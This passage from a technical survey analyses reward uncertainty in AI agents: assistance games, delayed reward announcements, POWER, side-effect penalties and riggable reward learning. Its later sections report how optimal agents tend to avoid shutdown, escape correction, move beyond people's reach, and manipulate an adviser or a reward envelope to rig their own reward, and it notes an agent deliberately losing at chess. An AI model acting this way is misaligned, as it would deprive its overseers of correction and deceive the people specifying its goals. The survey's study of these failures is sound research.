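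A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. Under goal 1, such a human always places the block at the side. Under goal 2, both placements are equally good, so the human picks the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in goal 1 is b, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

and no higher, however rational the robot assumes the human to be. If b is below 1/3, the new belief is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes goal 2. If the human starts on top, the robot also completes goal 2. A human who wants goal 1 has no way to get it.

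A pragmatic robot assumes that the human has thought about how a literal robot would respond. This gives the side a slight advantage for a human with goal 1 and the top a slight advantage for a human with goal 2. A fully rational human acts on even a slight advantage, so the robot is certain of the goal after one block, and the pair earns the maximum of 2 under either goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in every game where each goal has its own signalling actions and the human can signal without losing any reward. They also give a fast procedure for checking whether a game meets these conditions.

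The pragmatic robot's performance depends on whether people behave as it assumes. Suppose b is 0.1 and the human isn't trying to teach. The literal robot then completes goal 2 every time, for an expected reward of 1.8. The pragmatic robot is always right under goal 1, but under goal 2 it misreads half of the human's moves, and its expected reward is 1.1. With a human who teaches, it earns 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to such worries by arguing that the pragmatic robot is at least more responsive, so a person who knows its convention can get either result from it. They tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in this game, without human participants.

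### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

They first tried a standard learning algorithm, PPO, which adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. It learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't yet know the goal mostly places wrong blocks, and the shared reward also depends on what the human does, so the signal is very noisy. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network uses the history to predict the goal and the human's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose what to do. The network's prediction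 of the goal is a probability for each type of block at each location. This is enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, which depends only on the chance that the block belongs there.

The results with a simulated human and houses that the assistants had not seen in training were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
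| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search after training, so its advantage comes from what the network learned, not from extra computation during play.

In a user study, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones. AssistanceZero's human model combined planning with imitation of only five people over 18 sessions, and it matched real players' speed much better than models that only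 maximised reward.

Such experiments do not show how well any efficient method can do in the worst case. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game with many rounds in which the human's preference may change between rounds. In each round, the human acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The problem is easier to approximate because an assistant's policy gives the human a menu of action and response pairs, and each new pair adds less value when the menu is already good. Algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can reach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning rules whose average reward approaches at least this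 fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

### Whether there is a reward to infer

If the candidate reward functions don't include the right one, more data won't fix the omission. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can go on making mistakes indefinitely. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being uncertain about which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain about whether they have one. If some human values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the robot in an assistance game is estimating a utility function that doesn't exist. Its belief may still settle on one candidate, because Bayes' rule only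 compares the candidates with one another.

The same essay points out that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment may stop applying once the agent has changed that environment. This is less of a problem for the hidden-state model than for a single reward estimate, because a distribution can stay wide for outcomes that nobody has yet had to choose between, provided the prior includes that uncertainty from the start.

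Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider a person who is wrong about how the environment works. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. Any reward function that leads to the safe state under the person's beliefs makes the agent press the unsafe switch. They conclude that there may be no single true reward function for both the person and the agent. Their example depends on attaching the reward to the switches, since the agent can't act in the end states. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work under both sets of beliefs.

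An agent that learns from the person's choices still has to allow for the mistake. In the formula for Lᵢ(a), the returns Qᵢ must be those the person expects. If the agent instead computes them from its own correct model of the switches, it will see the person reach for the unsafe switch and infer that the person wants danger.

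## A reward that will be revealed later

Sometimes an agent can't learn its reward function through its own actions but knows that someone will announce it later. A taxi driver without a passenger can't discover the next destination by driving around, but can wait in a place from which many destinations are easy to reach. The agent's belief about the reward stays the same until the announcement and then becomes certain, which makes planning much simpler than in a general POMDP.

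### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this case as an assistance game, where only the human knows the reward function. Their delayed specification assistance game has four main assumptions:

- the human and the agent both see the state, and the human's actions don't affect it;
- the agent has a probability distribution over reward functions, which depend only on the state;
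- at a random time t, the human announces the complete and true reward function, and before then the agent learns nothing about it;
- the time t does not depend on the reward function or on anything the agent has done.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call their model of the human simplistic but argue that it fits many real situations, such as an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders. They are mainly interested in side effects. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room, forgets to account for the furniture, and later corrects the reward function. If the robot has already broken a chair, the correction comes too late. A robot that expects a correction has a reason to leave the chair alone, even if its present reward function gives chairs no value.

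### Before and after the announcement

After the announcement, the agent should follow the best policy for the announced reward function. The remaining problem is what to do until then. Let V*(s, R) be the best expected return from state s under reward function R. If the announcement comes at time t, the expected return is

E[ Σ γⁱ R(sᵢ) + γᵗ V*(sₜ, R) ]

with the sum running over the steps i before t. The agent's behaviour in those steps cannot depend on R, so R can be replaced by its mean R̄ there, as in the theorem about the mean reward. The state sₜ doesn't depend on R either, so the second term needs only the average optimal value,

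V̄(s) = E[ V*(s, R) ]

which is the average, over the candidates, of the best return under each. The expected return is then

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

where the only remaining uncertainty is about t and the transitions. This is the first theorem of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli. Before the announcement, the agent should balance the mean reward it collects against the average optimal value of the state in which the announcement will find it. Averaging the best returns was a mistake for an agent that would never learn its reward function. Here it is correct, but only from the announcement onwards.

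In the three-job example, the rewards depend on actions instead of states, but the same argument applies. The average optimal value is 8 until the agent does a job and 0 afterwards. If the announcement will come after exactly n waits, waiting for it is worth 8 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.25 for four waits and 4.72 for five, while doing A immediately is worth 5. The agent should therefore wait if the announcement is at most four steps away.

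### POWER

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli state the theorem in terms of POWER, a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, introduced for an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, R) − R(s) ]

This adjusts the average optimal value in two ways. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and has no control over that reward. It also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, because returns usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is the constant reward per step, starting at the next step, that would be worth as much as the agent's future opportunities. Substituting it into the theorem and multiplying everything by 1 − γ gives the published form:

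(1 − γ) · E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ) ]

with the sum now including step t. In the three-job example, the start state itself pays nothing, so its POWER is (0.1/0.9) × 8 = 0.89. After any job it is 0.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is, or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must return at the next step, its POWER is 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9, because it can collect the second reward only every other step.

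Two special cases follow from the theorem. If the mean reward is the same in every state, the agent should consider only POWER. If POWER is the same in every state, the agent should plan for the mean reward as if the true reward would never be revealed.

POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the agent is certain that only an inescapable state has reward, that state has the highest POWER, although the agent can do nothing there.

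### A constant chance of being told

Now suppose that the agent hears the announcement with probability p at each step, starting after its first action. The second theorem of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli is that the best policy before the announcement is an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions. Its reward function is

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

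and its discount factor is (1 − p)γ.

They prove this by rearranging a sum over all possible announcement times, but a Bellman equation gives a shorter proof. Let V(s) be the value of being in s without having heard the announcement. Let U(s) be the value of arriving in s just before the agent finds out whether the announcement has come. Then

V(s) = R̄(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

U(s) = p · V̄(s) + (1 − p) · V(s)

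Substituting the first equation into the second gives

U(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s) + (1 − p)γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

which is the Bellman equation of the MDP in the theorem. The extra factor 1 − p in the discount is the probability that the agent remains uninformed for another step.

In the three-job example, let W be the value of waiting until the announcement. After one wait, the agent either hears the announcement and can expect 8, or is in the same position as before:

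W = 0.9 · ( 8p + (1 − p) · W )

W = 7.2p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

The value of waiting is 3.8 for p = 0.1, 5.1 for p = 0.2 and 6.5 for p = 0.5. It exceeds 5 when p is above 5/27, or about 0.185, so the agent should wait in that case and otherwise take A.

With p = 0.2 the announcement takes five steps on average, and waiting for it is worthwhile, although waiting for an announcement that always takes exactly five steps was not. The random announcement is worth more because, with discounting, the agent gains more when it comes a given number of steps early than it loses when it comes the same number late.

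The theorem also reduces the computation, because an MDP is much easier to solve than a POMDP. But the planner must first find V̄ by solving one MDP for each candidate reward function or for a sample of them.

### Why the chance must be constant

If p is constant, the waiting time has a geometric distribution, the only memoryless discrete distribution. However long the agent has waited, the remaining waiting time has the same distribution, so the agent can choose its action from the current state alone. With any other distribution, the best action may depend on how long the agent has waited.

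For example, suppose an adviser is equally likely to be reliable, with a probability of 1/2 of speaking at each step, or to have forgotten the agent completely. The chance of an announcement after the first wait is 1/4, so waiting once and then taking A if nothing comes is worth

0.9 · ( 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5 ) = 5.18

which is better than 5. After one silent step, the probability that the adviser is reliable falls to 1/3, and the chance of hearing something at the next step falls to 1/6. Another wait would be worth only 4.95, so the agent should take A. The agent is in the same state at both times but should act differently. If it waited for as long as necessary, it could expect only 3.27.

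The planner can handle such cases by adding the elapsed time to the state. The result is a larger but still ordinary MDP. A constant p is therefore needed to keep the policy simple, but not to avoid the full difficulty of a POMDP.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend the geometric distribution when the agent knows only the average time to the announcement, because it has the highest entropy of all discrete distributions with that mean. This is a reasonable starting point, but an agent that keeps using it will never treat a long silence as a sign that no announcement is coming, and in the three-job example it could wait forever.

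### Attainable utility preservation

Several methods for avoiding side effects preceded the game. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. In the version that the later experiments used, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

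where R is the designer's reward function, ∅ the action of doing nothing, and λ the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get after the action under the i-th of n auxiliary reward functions. These functions can be random. The idea is that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others. Breaking a machine, for instance, is bad for every goal that requires the machine, probably including the one that the designer had in mind.

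In the three-job example, waiting is the action of doing nothing, and R1 and R2 can serve as auxiliary reward functions. Taking A changes the attainable return from 9 to 10 under R1 and from 5.4 to 0 under R2, so the average absolute change is 3.2. If the designer's reward is the mean reward, A scores 5 − 3.2λ and waiting scores 0. The agent takes A if λ is below about 1.56 and waits if λ is above that.

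Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that one can write the solution of their game in a similar way. For a constant p, the best policy before the announcement maximises

R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) · ( E[ V̄(sᵢ^∅) ] − V̄(sᵢ) )

at each step i, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where sᵢ^∅ is the state the agent would have reached by following a default policy from the beginning. The odds of being told, p/(1 − p), take the place of λ. With p = 0.2, the odds are 0.25. An agent that takes A has an average optimal value of 0 from then on, compared with 8 by default, so it pays a penalty of 2 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.72 these penalties add up to 5.14, which is slightly more than A's mean payoff of 5 and equal to the value of waiting.

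The odds go to 0 as p goes to 0, so an agent that expects to learn the reward soon has more reason to preserve its options, and one that expects a long delay should take A. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that includes the same work, mistakenly adds that the odds go to infinity, and concludes that AUP should become more conservative when correction is further away.

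The two formulas are also less alike than they look. In the game, the default term is the same whatever the agent does, so removing it would not change the best policy. In AUP, the default matters because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the agent could pick up a free tool that adds 1 to the payoff of every job. An agent that solves the game would take the tool if this caused no delay, but an AUP agent would be penalized for taking it.

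*Conservative Agency* defends the absolute value with a case that the game doesn't include. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, escaping raises its attainable returns, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage escape. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game.

### Two gridworld experiments

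They tested AUP by the game's criterion in two small grid worlds. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. In both worlds, the agent's initial reward function covers only reaching a goal square. A plain agent followed the best policy for this reward function, while an AUP agent also had a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary reward functions.

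The announcement came after 10 steps. Each agent's score was the return it had collected by then under a new reward function, plus the best return it could still get under that function. The table gives the AUP agent's results relative to the plain agent's.

| Test reward function | Measure | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions | Cases in which AUP scored higher | 780 | 493 |
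| 1,000 random functions | Mean advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random functions | Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Goal pays 1, side effect costs 2 | Advantage of AUP | 472 | 495 |
| The same with signs reversed | Advantage of AUP | −2 | −20 |

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.996, the score for a random reward function can't exceed 250, so the mean advantage in Options is about 6% of the maximum. In Damage, AUP typically did no better than the plain agent, and its small mean advantage came from a minority of cases with large gains. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli say they don't know why the two worlds differ.

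The large advantages in the fourth row are less informative, because AUP was designed to pass this kind of test. The more interesting case is the last row, where the designer turns out to want the crate in the corner. The AUP agent loses little by waiting, because it can still push the crate there after the announcement. An agent that has already pushed the crate into the corner can't undo the push.

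The random test functions came from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary functions, so the experiment did not test how AUP performs when its designer assumes the wrong distribution. The comparison also lacks an agent that solves the game exactly. Including one would be feasible in worlds this small and would show how much of the possible gain AUP achieves. A variant of AUP without the absolute value produced the same policies before the announcement, so these tests give no evidence for or against penalising gains.

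### Preparing for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Their agent knows the reward for its current task and receives an additional reward for being able to complete future ones. Each possible future task is to reach some goal state g, which pays 1. If the best route from s to g takes N steps, the task is worth γᴺ. The additional reward in state s is

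β · (1 − γ) · (average over all goal states g of E[ γᴺ ])

The factor 1 − γ is the chance that a new task arrives at each step, and it becomes 1 when the current task ends. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe the method as approximately the special case of their second theorem where the distribution is uniform over reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state. But Krakovna and colleagues set the weight β to the largest value at which the agent still completes its current task, rather than deriving it from a probability.

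Rewarding the agent for future tasks can make it interfere with other people. Suppose a person is about to eat a plate of sushi. Eating it would make any future task that involves the sushi impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as a case in which an agent with no current task could collect more of the additional reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing.

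Their remedy compares the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy from the start. Both try to reach the goal state, and the agent receives its reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, a future task is therefore worth the smaller of its value from the agent's state and its value from the default state. The agent gets no reward for preserving the sushi, because the default policy would have let the person eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes all interference incentives in deterministic environments, but they have no proof for random ones.

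They tested the method in grid worlds, including a sushi restaurant, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and a room with a crate that the agent had to move. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Additional reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Crate: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ability to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
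| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, neural-network version | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state fails with the crate because the agent can't reach its goal without making that state unreachable. Since it will lose the reward anyway, it has no reason to move the crate carefully. The future-task agent does have a reason, because pushing the crate to a better position keeps many other states reachable. In a harder puzzle with three crates, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural-network version averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent with no additional reward.

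In the game of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, no default policy affects the agent's choice, so the game can produce interference. In the three-job example, suppose a colleague is about to take job B unless the agent blocks them. Losing B would lower the average optimal value from 8 to 7, so the agent has a reason to block the colleague. Blocking is a mistake if the owner would rather let the colleague have the job. But a distribution over the owner's true reward function should include that preference, and the agent would then take it into account. A uniform distribution over goal states includes no such preferences, and the default policy partly compensates for this.

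Papers still disagree about how to apply the default policy. At each step, *Conservative Agency* compares acting with doing nothing from the current state. It argues that comparing with having done nothing since the beginning could lead a robot to rescue a vase from disposal, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away to restore the default outcome. Krakovna and colleagues give an example against the stepwise comparison. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise comparison, as AUP does, but penalises only losses.

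Robot planners have used the same idea without a default policy. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot minimises the cost of its current task plus the expected cost of later ones. In one example, the first task is to move block A to a red region. A short-sighted robot puts another block, F, in a blue region that the next task needs, and then has to move F again. The anticipatory robot puts F elsewhere from the start, at a slightly higher initial cost. A robot with no task yet can prepare by moving to the state with the lowest expected future cost. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extends this to continuous positions. These planners minimise expected cost, whereas the game maximises average optimal value, but both require a distribution over what will come next.

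### Power and correction

The seemingly cautious strategy of keeping options open can also mean acquiring resources and control. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it, or may move too far away for people to reach it.

Neither problem can arise inside their game, because the announcement comes at a time the agent can't affect. A planner that relies on this assumption can still cause the second problem in practice. Suppose the agent can wait in a remote place where it earns a reward of 0.1 per step, but no adviser will ever reach it. If the planner wrongly uses p = 0.2 there, it values waiting there at 5.5, compared with 5.14 at the start. The agent therefore goes there and waits forever for an announcement, for an actual return of 1. If the planner used p = 0 for the remote place, the agent would stay within reach.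 The equation for U allows this, since p can differ from state to state.

Resisting correction is harder to rule out. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in many environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. The proof compares reward functions that differ only in which state gets which reward. Suppose an agent can choose one of ten states to stay in forever, all with different rewards, and one of the ten is shutdown. Shutdown is best in only a tenth of the possible assignments. An agent whose distribution over reward functions treats these states alike will also avoid shutdown before the reward is announced, because shutting down would remove the other nine options.

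The wider importance of such theorems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they do not establish a strong enough claim to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no such notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face. Both papers concern predictions about agents whose goals are unknown. An agent that solves the delayed specification game, however, has POWER in its objective by design, and for a given distribution POWER does rank every state. What such an agent will do depends on the environment, and in the three-job example it preserves POWER just by waiting.

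*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. This benefits the owner if the agent will use those options for the owner after the announcement. Other people may not benefit, and the owner may not either if the announcement never arrives.

### Choosing the distribution

The theorems take the distribution over reward functions as given. In the three-job example, a small change in it can matter a great deal. If M is the highest mean payoff of any job, the agent should wait when

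p > M / ( 9 · (V̄ − M) )

which gives the following thresholds:

| Probability of R1 | Best job without waiting | Average optimal value | Wait if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A or C, worth 4 | 7.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | A, worth 5 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | A, worth 6 | 8.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | A, worth 8 | 9.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | A, worth 9 | 9.6 | Never |

The scale of the candidate reward functions also matters. If we triple the rewards in R2, the threshold for equal probabilities rises only from 0.19 to 0.2, but an agent that doesn't wait switches to B.

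Even an uninformative distribution favors particular behavior. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the mean reward is the same in every state, so the agent acts only to preserve its options until the announcement. AUP and the future-task method avoid this by adding a known reward for the current task. They therefore combine one reward function with an unrelated set of others, whereas in the game a single distribution determines both the mean reward and the average optimal value.

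Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify, but suggest that methods like AUP work reasonably well without an accurate one. *Conservative Agency* provides some evidence for this, since as few as five random auxiliary reward functions prevented the side effect in the crate world. But the crate is an easy case, because pushing it into the corner makes many states unreachable, which reduces what the agent can achieve under most reward functions. Random functions give much less protection to something that matters to the owner but has little effect on the agent's other options.

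The agent also has to know how reliable the announcement will be. Suppose the announcement identifies the right reward function with probability only 0.8, and no further message will follow. The agent's expected reward after the announcement is then 6.4 instead of 8, the same as with the test of that accuracy before subtracting the test's cost. The agent should wait only if p exceeds 0.40, which is more than twice the threshold for an announcement that is always right.

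## Rewards that the agent can influence

In the delayed specification game, the agent cannot affect the announcement. But an agent that learns its reward function from people can often affect what they tell it, and sometimes what they want. If its program scores each plan by the reward function in force at the end, the agent can raise its score by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

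Suppose an owner wants the agent to act on either R1 or R2 and sends a message naming the right one. If the agent tampers with the message, it biases what it learns, but the owner's wishes stay the same. If the agent instead persuades the owner to want something else, it changes the reward itself, and it is no longer obvious that her old wishes should be the standard. Both cases differ from one in which the reward function switches independently of the agent, and the agent can only predict the switches.

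### The steering calculation

In the three-job example, suppose the agent can learn the true reward function from an adviser without delay or loss of reward. It then does A or B, depending on the answer, and expects a reward of 8. Now suppose the agent's program adopts whichever reward function the adviser names, and the agent can make the adviser name R1, whatever the truth is, by giving up 1 unit of reward beforehand. If the agent steers the adviser this way, it does A and scores 10 − 1 = 9 by the adopted reward function. This is more than 8, so it steers. By the original reward, however, A yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the plan's expected value is only 5 − 1 = 4.

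| Plan | Score by the reward in force | Return if R1 is right | Return if R2 is right | Worth by the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do the best job | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Steer, then do A | 9 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Do A at once | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Steering is worse than doing A at once under both candidate reward functions, because the agent does the same job and gets 1 less reward. The agent still prefers steering, because without an answer its program scores A by the mean reward.

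The incentive to steer is strongest when R1 is least likely. If R1 has probability p, asking is worth 6 + 4p and steering scores 9 regardless of p, so the agent steers if p is below 3/4. At p = 0.1, steering scores 2.6 more than asking, but under the original reward, steering is worth nothing and asking is worth 6.4.

An agent that updated its belief by Bayes' rule would not steer the answer, because it would know that a fixed answer carries no information and its belief in R1 would stay at p. The steering results from a learning rule that counts the answer as evidence even when it is fixed.

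### Riggable and influenceable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study such rules in general. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each, which produces a complete history h. A reward function R gives each complete history a total return R(h). A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that assigns probabilities P(R | h, ρ) to the candidates once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is then

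V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

with the first sum over histories and the second over candidates. The history enters the inner sum twice. It determines the return under each candidate, and it also determines how much each candidate counts. An agent that maximises V will use both.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent doesn't control. Let μ be the environment, about which the agent has a prior. There must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

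P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) · P(μ | h)

with the sum over environments. Learning about the reward is then just learning about the environment.

A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent will end up with,

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point in the history onwards. With R1 and R2 as the only candidates, this means that the agent can't change its overall probability of ending up with R1. Steering raises that probability from 1/2 to 1, so the adviser process is riggable.

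Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because updated beliefs about the environment average out to the prior under any policy. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since the child learns the same fact from either one. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Asking either one yields "banker" half the time, but when they would disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides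 the career.

Unriggable processes can still lead to very bad outcomes. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Either way, the probability that the agent is rewarded for a white win rather than a black win is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule and deliberately loses.

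Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward after each history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart may need reward functions that nobody proposed. For example, when the parents answer independently, one construction assigns the environment in which both say "banker" a reward of 3/2 times the banker function minus 1/2 times the doctor function. The result also applies to the chess process, so an uninfluenceable process can make the agent lose on purpose too.

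### Choosing a policy that is worse under every candidate

Unriggable processes do have one safeguard. The agent never chooses a policy if another is certain to return more under every candidate. To see why, suppose there are two candidates and policy X always returns more than policy Y under both. For each candidate, pick a number between Y's best return and X's worst, and call these numbers g₁ and g₂. If the agent ends up with R1 with probability q, X scores more than

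q·g₁ + (1 − q)·g₂

and Y scores less. In an unriggable process q is the same for both policies, so X scores more than Y.

The argument fails if the agent can change q. In the steering calculation, q is 1/2 for doing A immediately and 1 for steering, so the two policies have different thresholds, and the policy that is worse under both candidates can score higher.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if the candidates have suitable rewards. Since the process is riggable, there is a point at which two actions, X and Y, lead to different average reward functions. Take the last such point, so that nothing the agent does later affects the average. Let R_X be the average after X and R_Y the average after Y. Now replace the candidates with new ones, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that every new candidate pays exactly 1 less after X than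 after Y. There is still room to choose the levels as follows:

| Average reward function | Return if the agent takes X | Return if the agent takes Y |
|---|---|---|
| R_X, in force after X | 1 | 2 |
| R_Y, in force after Y | −1 | 0 |

All other histories return 0. The agent evaluates X using R_X, which gives 1, and Y using R_Y, which gives 0, so it takes X even though Y scores higher than X under every candidate. The learning process is the same as before, and only the rewards attached to its candidates have changed.

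The zero point of each candidate reward function therefore affects what a rigging agent does. For example, subtracting 5 from every policy's return under R1 doesn't change the choice of a planner that uses the mean reward. But for the rigging agent, steering now scores 4 and asking scores 5.5, so it asks. The preferences and the adviser are unchanged, so a riggable agent may behave well only because of where someone happened to set the zero points.

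### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues propose to score the agent by the reward function that the process would have produced under some default policy π₀. In each environment μ, the probability of reward function R becomes

P(R | μ, η) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

with the sum over histories. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

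They illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write one itself and put it inside. If the agent must instead maximise the one the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing this. In the three-job example, the default policy could be to ask the adviser without paying. Steering is then worth 4 and asking is worth 8, so the agent asks.

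In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent moves around a small grid where it can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It loses 0.1 in reward each turn. The agent can ask its father, one square away, or its mother, two squares away, which reward function to use. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches and gives the two reward functions equal weight if it asks neither. A counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her, because its default policy is to go to her. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each case.

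| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own score | Standard agent's true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Both agents know the probabilities of the answers. In the first row, the standard agent could go straight to the money, but it walks to the mother first because only her spoken answer gives the banker function full weight. The detour reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function. In the second row, asking would leave it with the less rewarding career, so it avoids both parents and takes the money, although it could predict the answer. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and does the wrong thing whenever the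 mother would have disagreed.

The true return in the table uses the counterfactual agent's own criterion, so that agent was bound to do at least as well. The experiment illustrates the failures, but it can't show that the mother's answer is the right criterion. If the default policy were to ask the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third row would be optimal.

The repair also requires the designer to choose the default policy in advance and the agent to be able to infer what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. An owner who wants to be able to correct the agent freely must give up some of this protection.

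*The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions another remedy, from earlier work by Everitt and co-authors, in which the agent evaluates every future by its current reward function. In the three-job example, such an agent would also value steering at 4. This standard is sensible if the message has changed but the owner's wishes haven't, and more questionable if both have changed.

### Dynamic reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose evaluations can change in response to an AI system. Their dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) is the tuple

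(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

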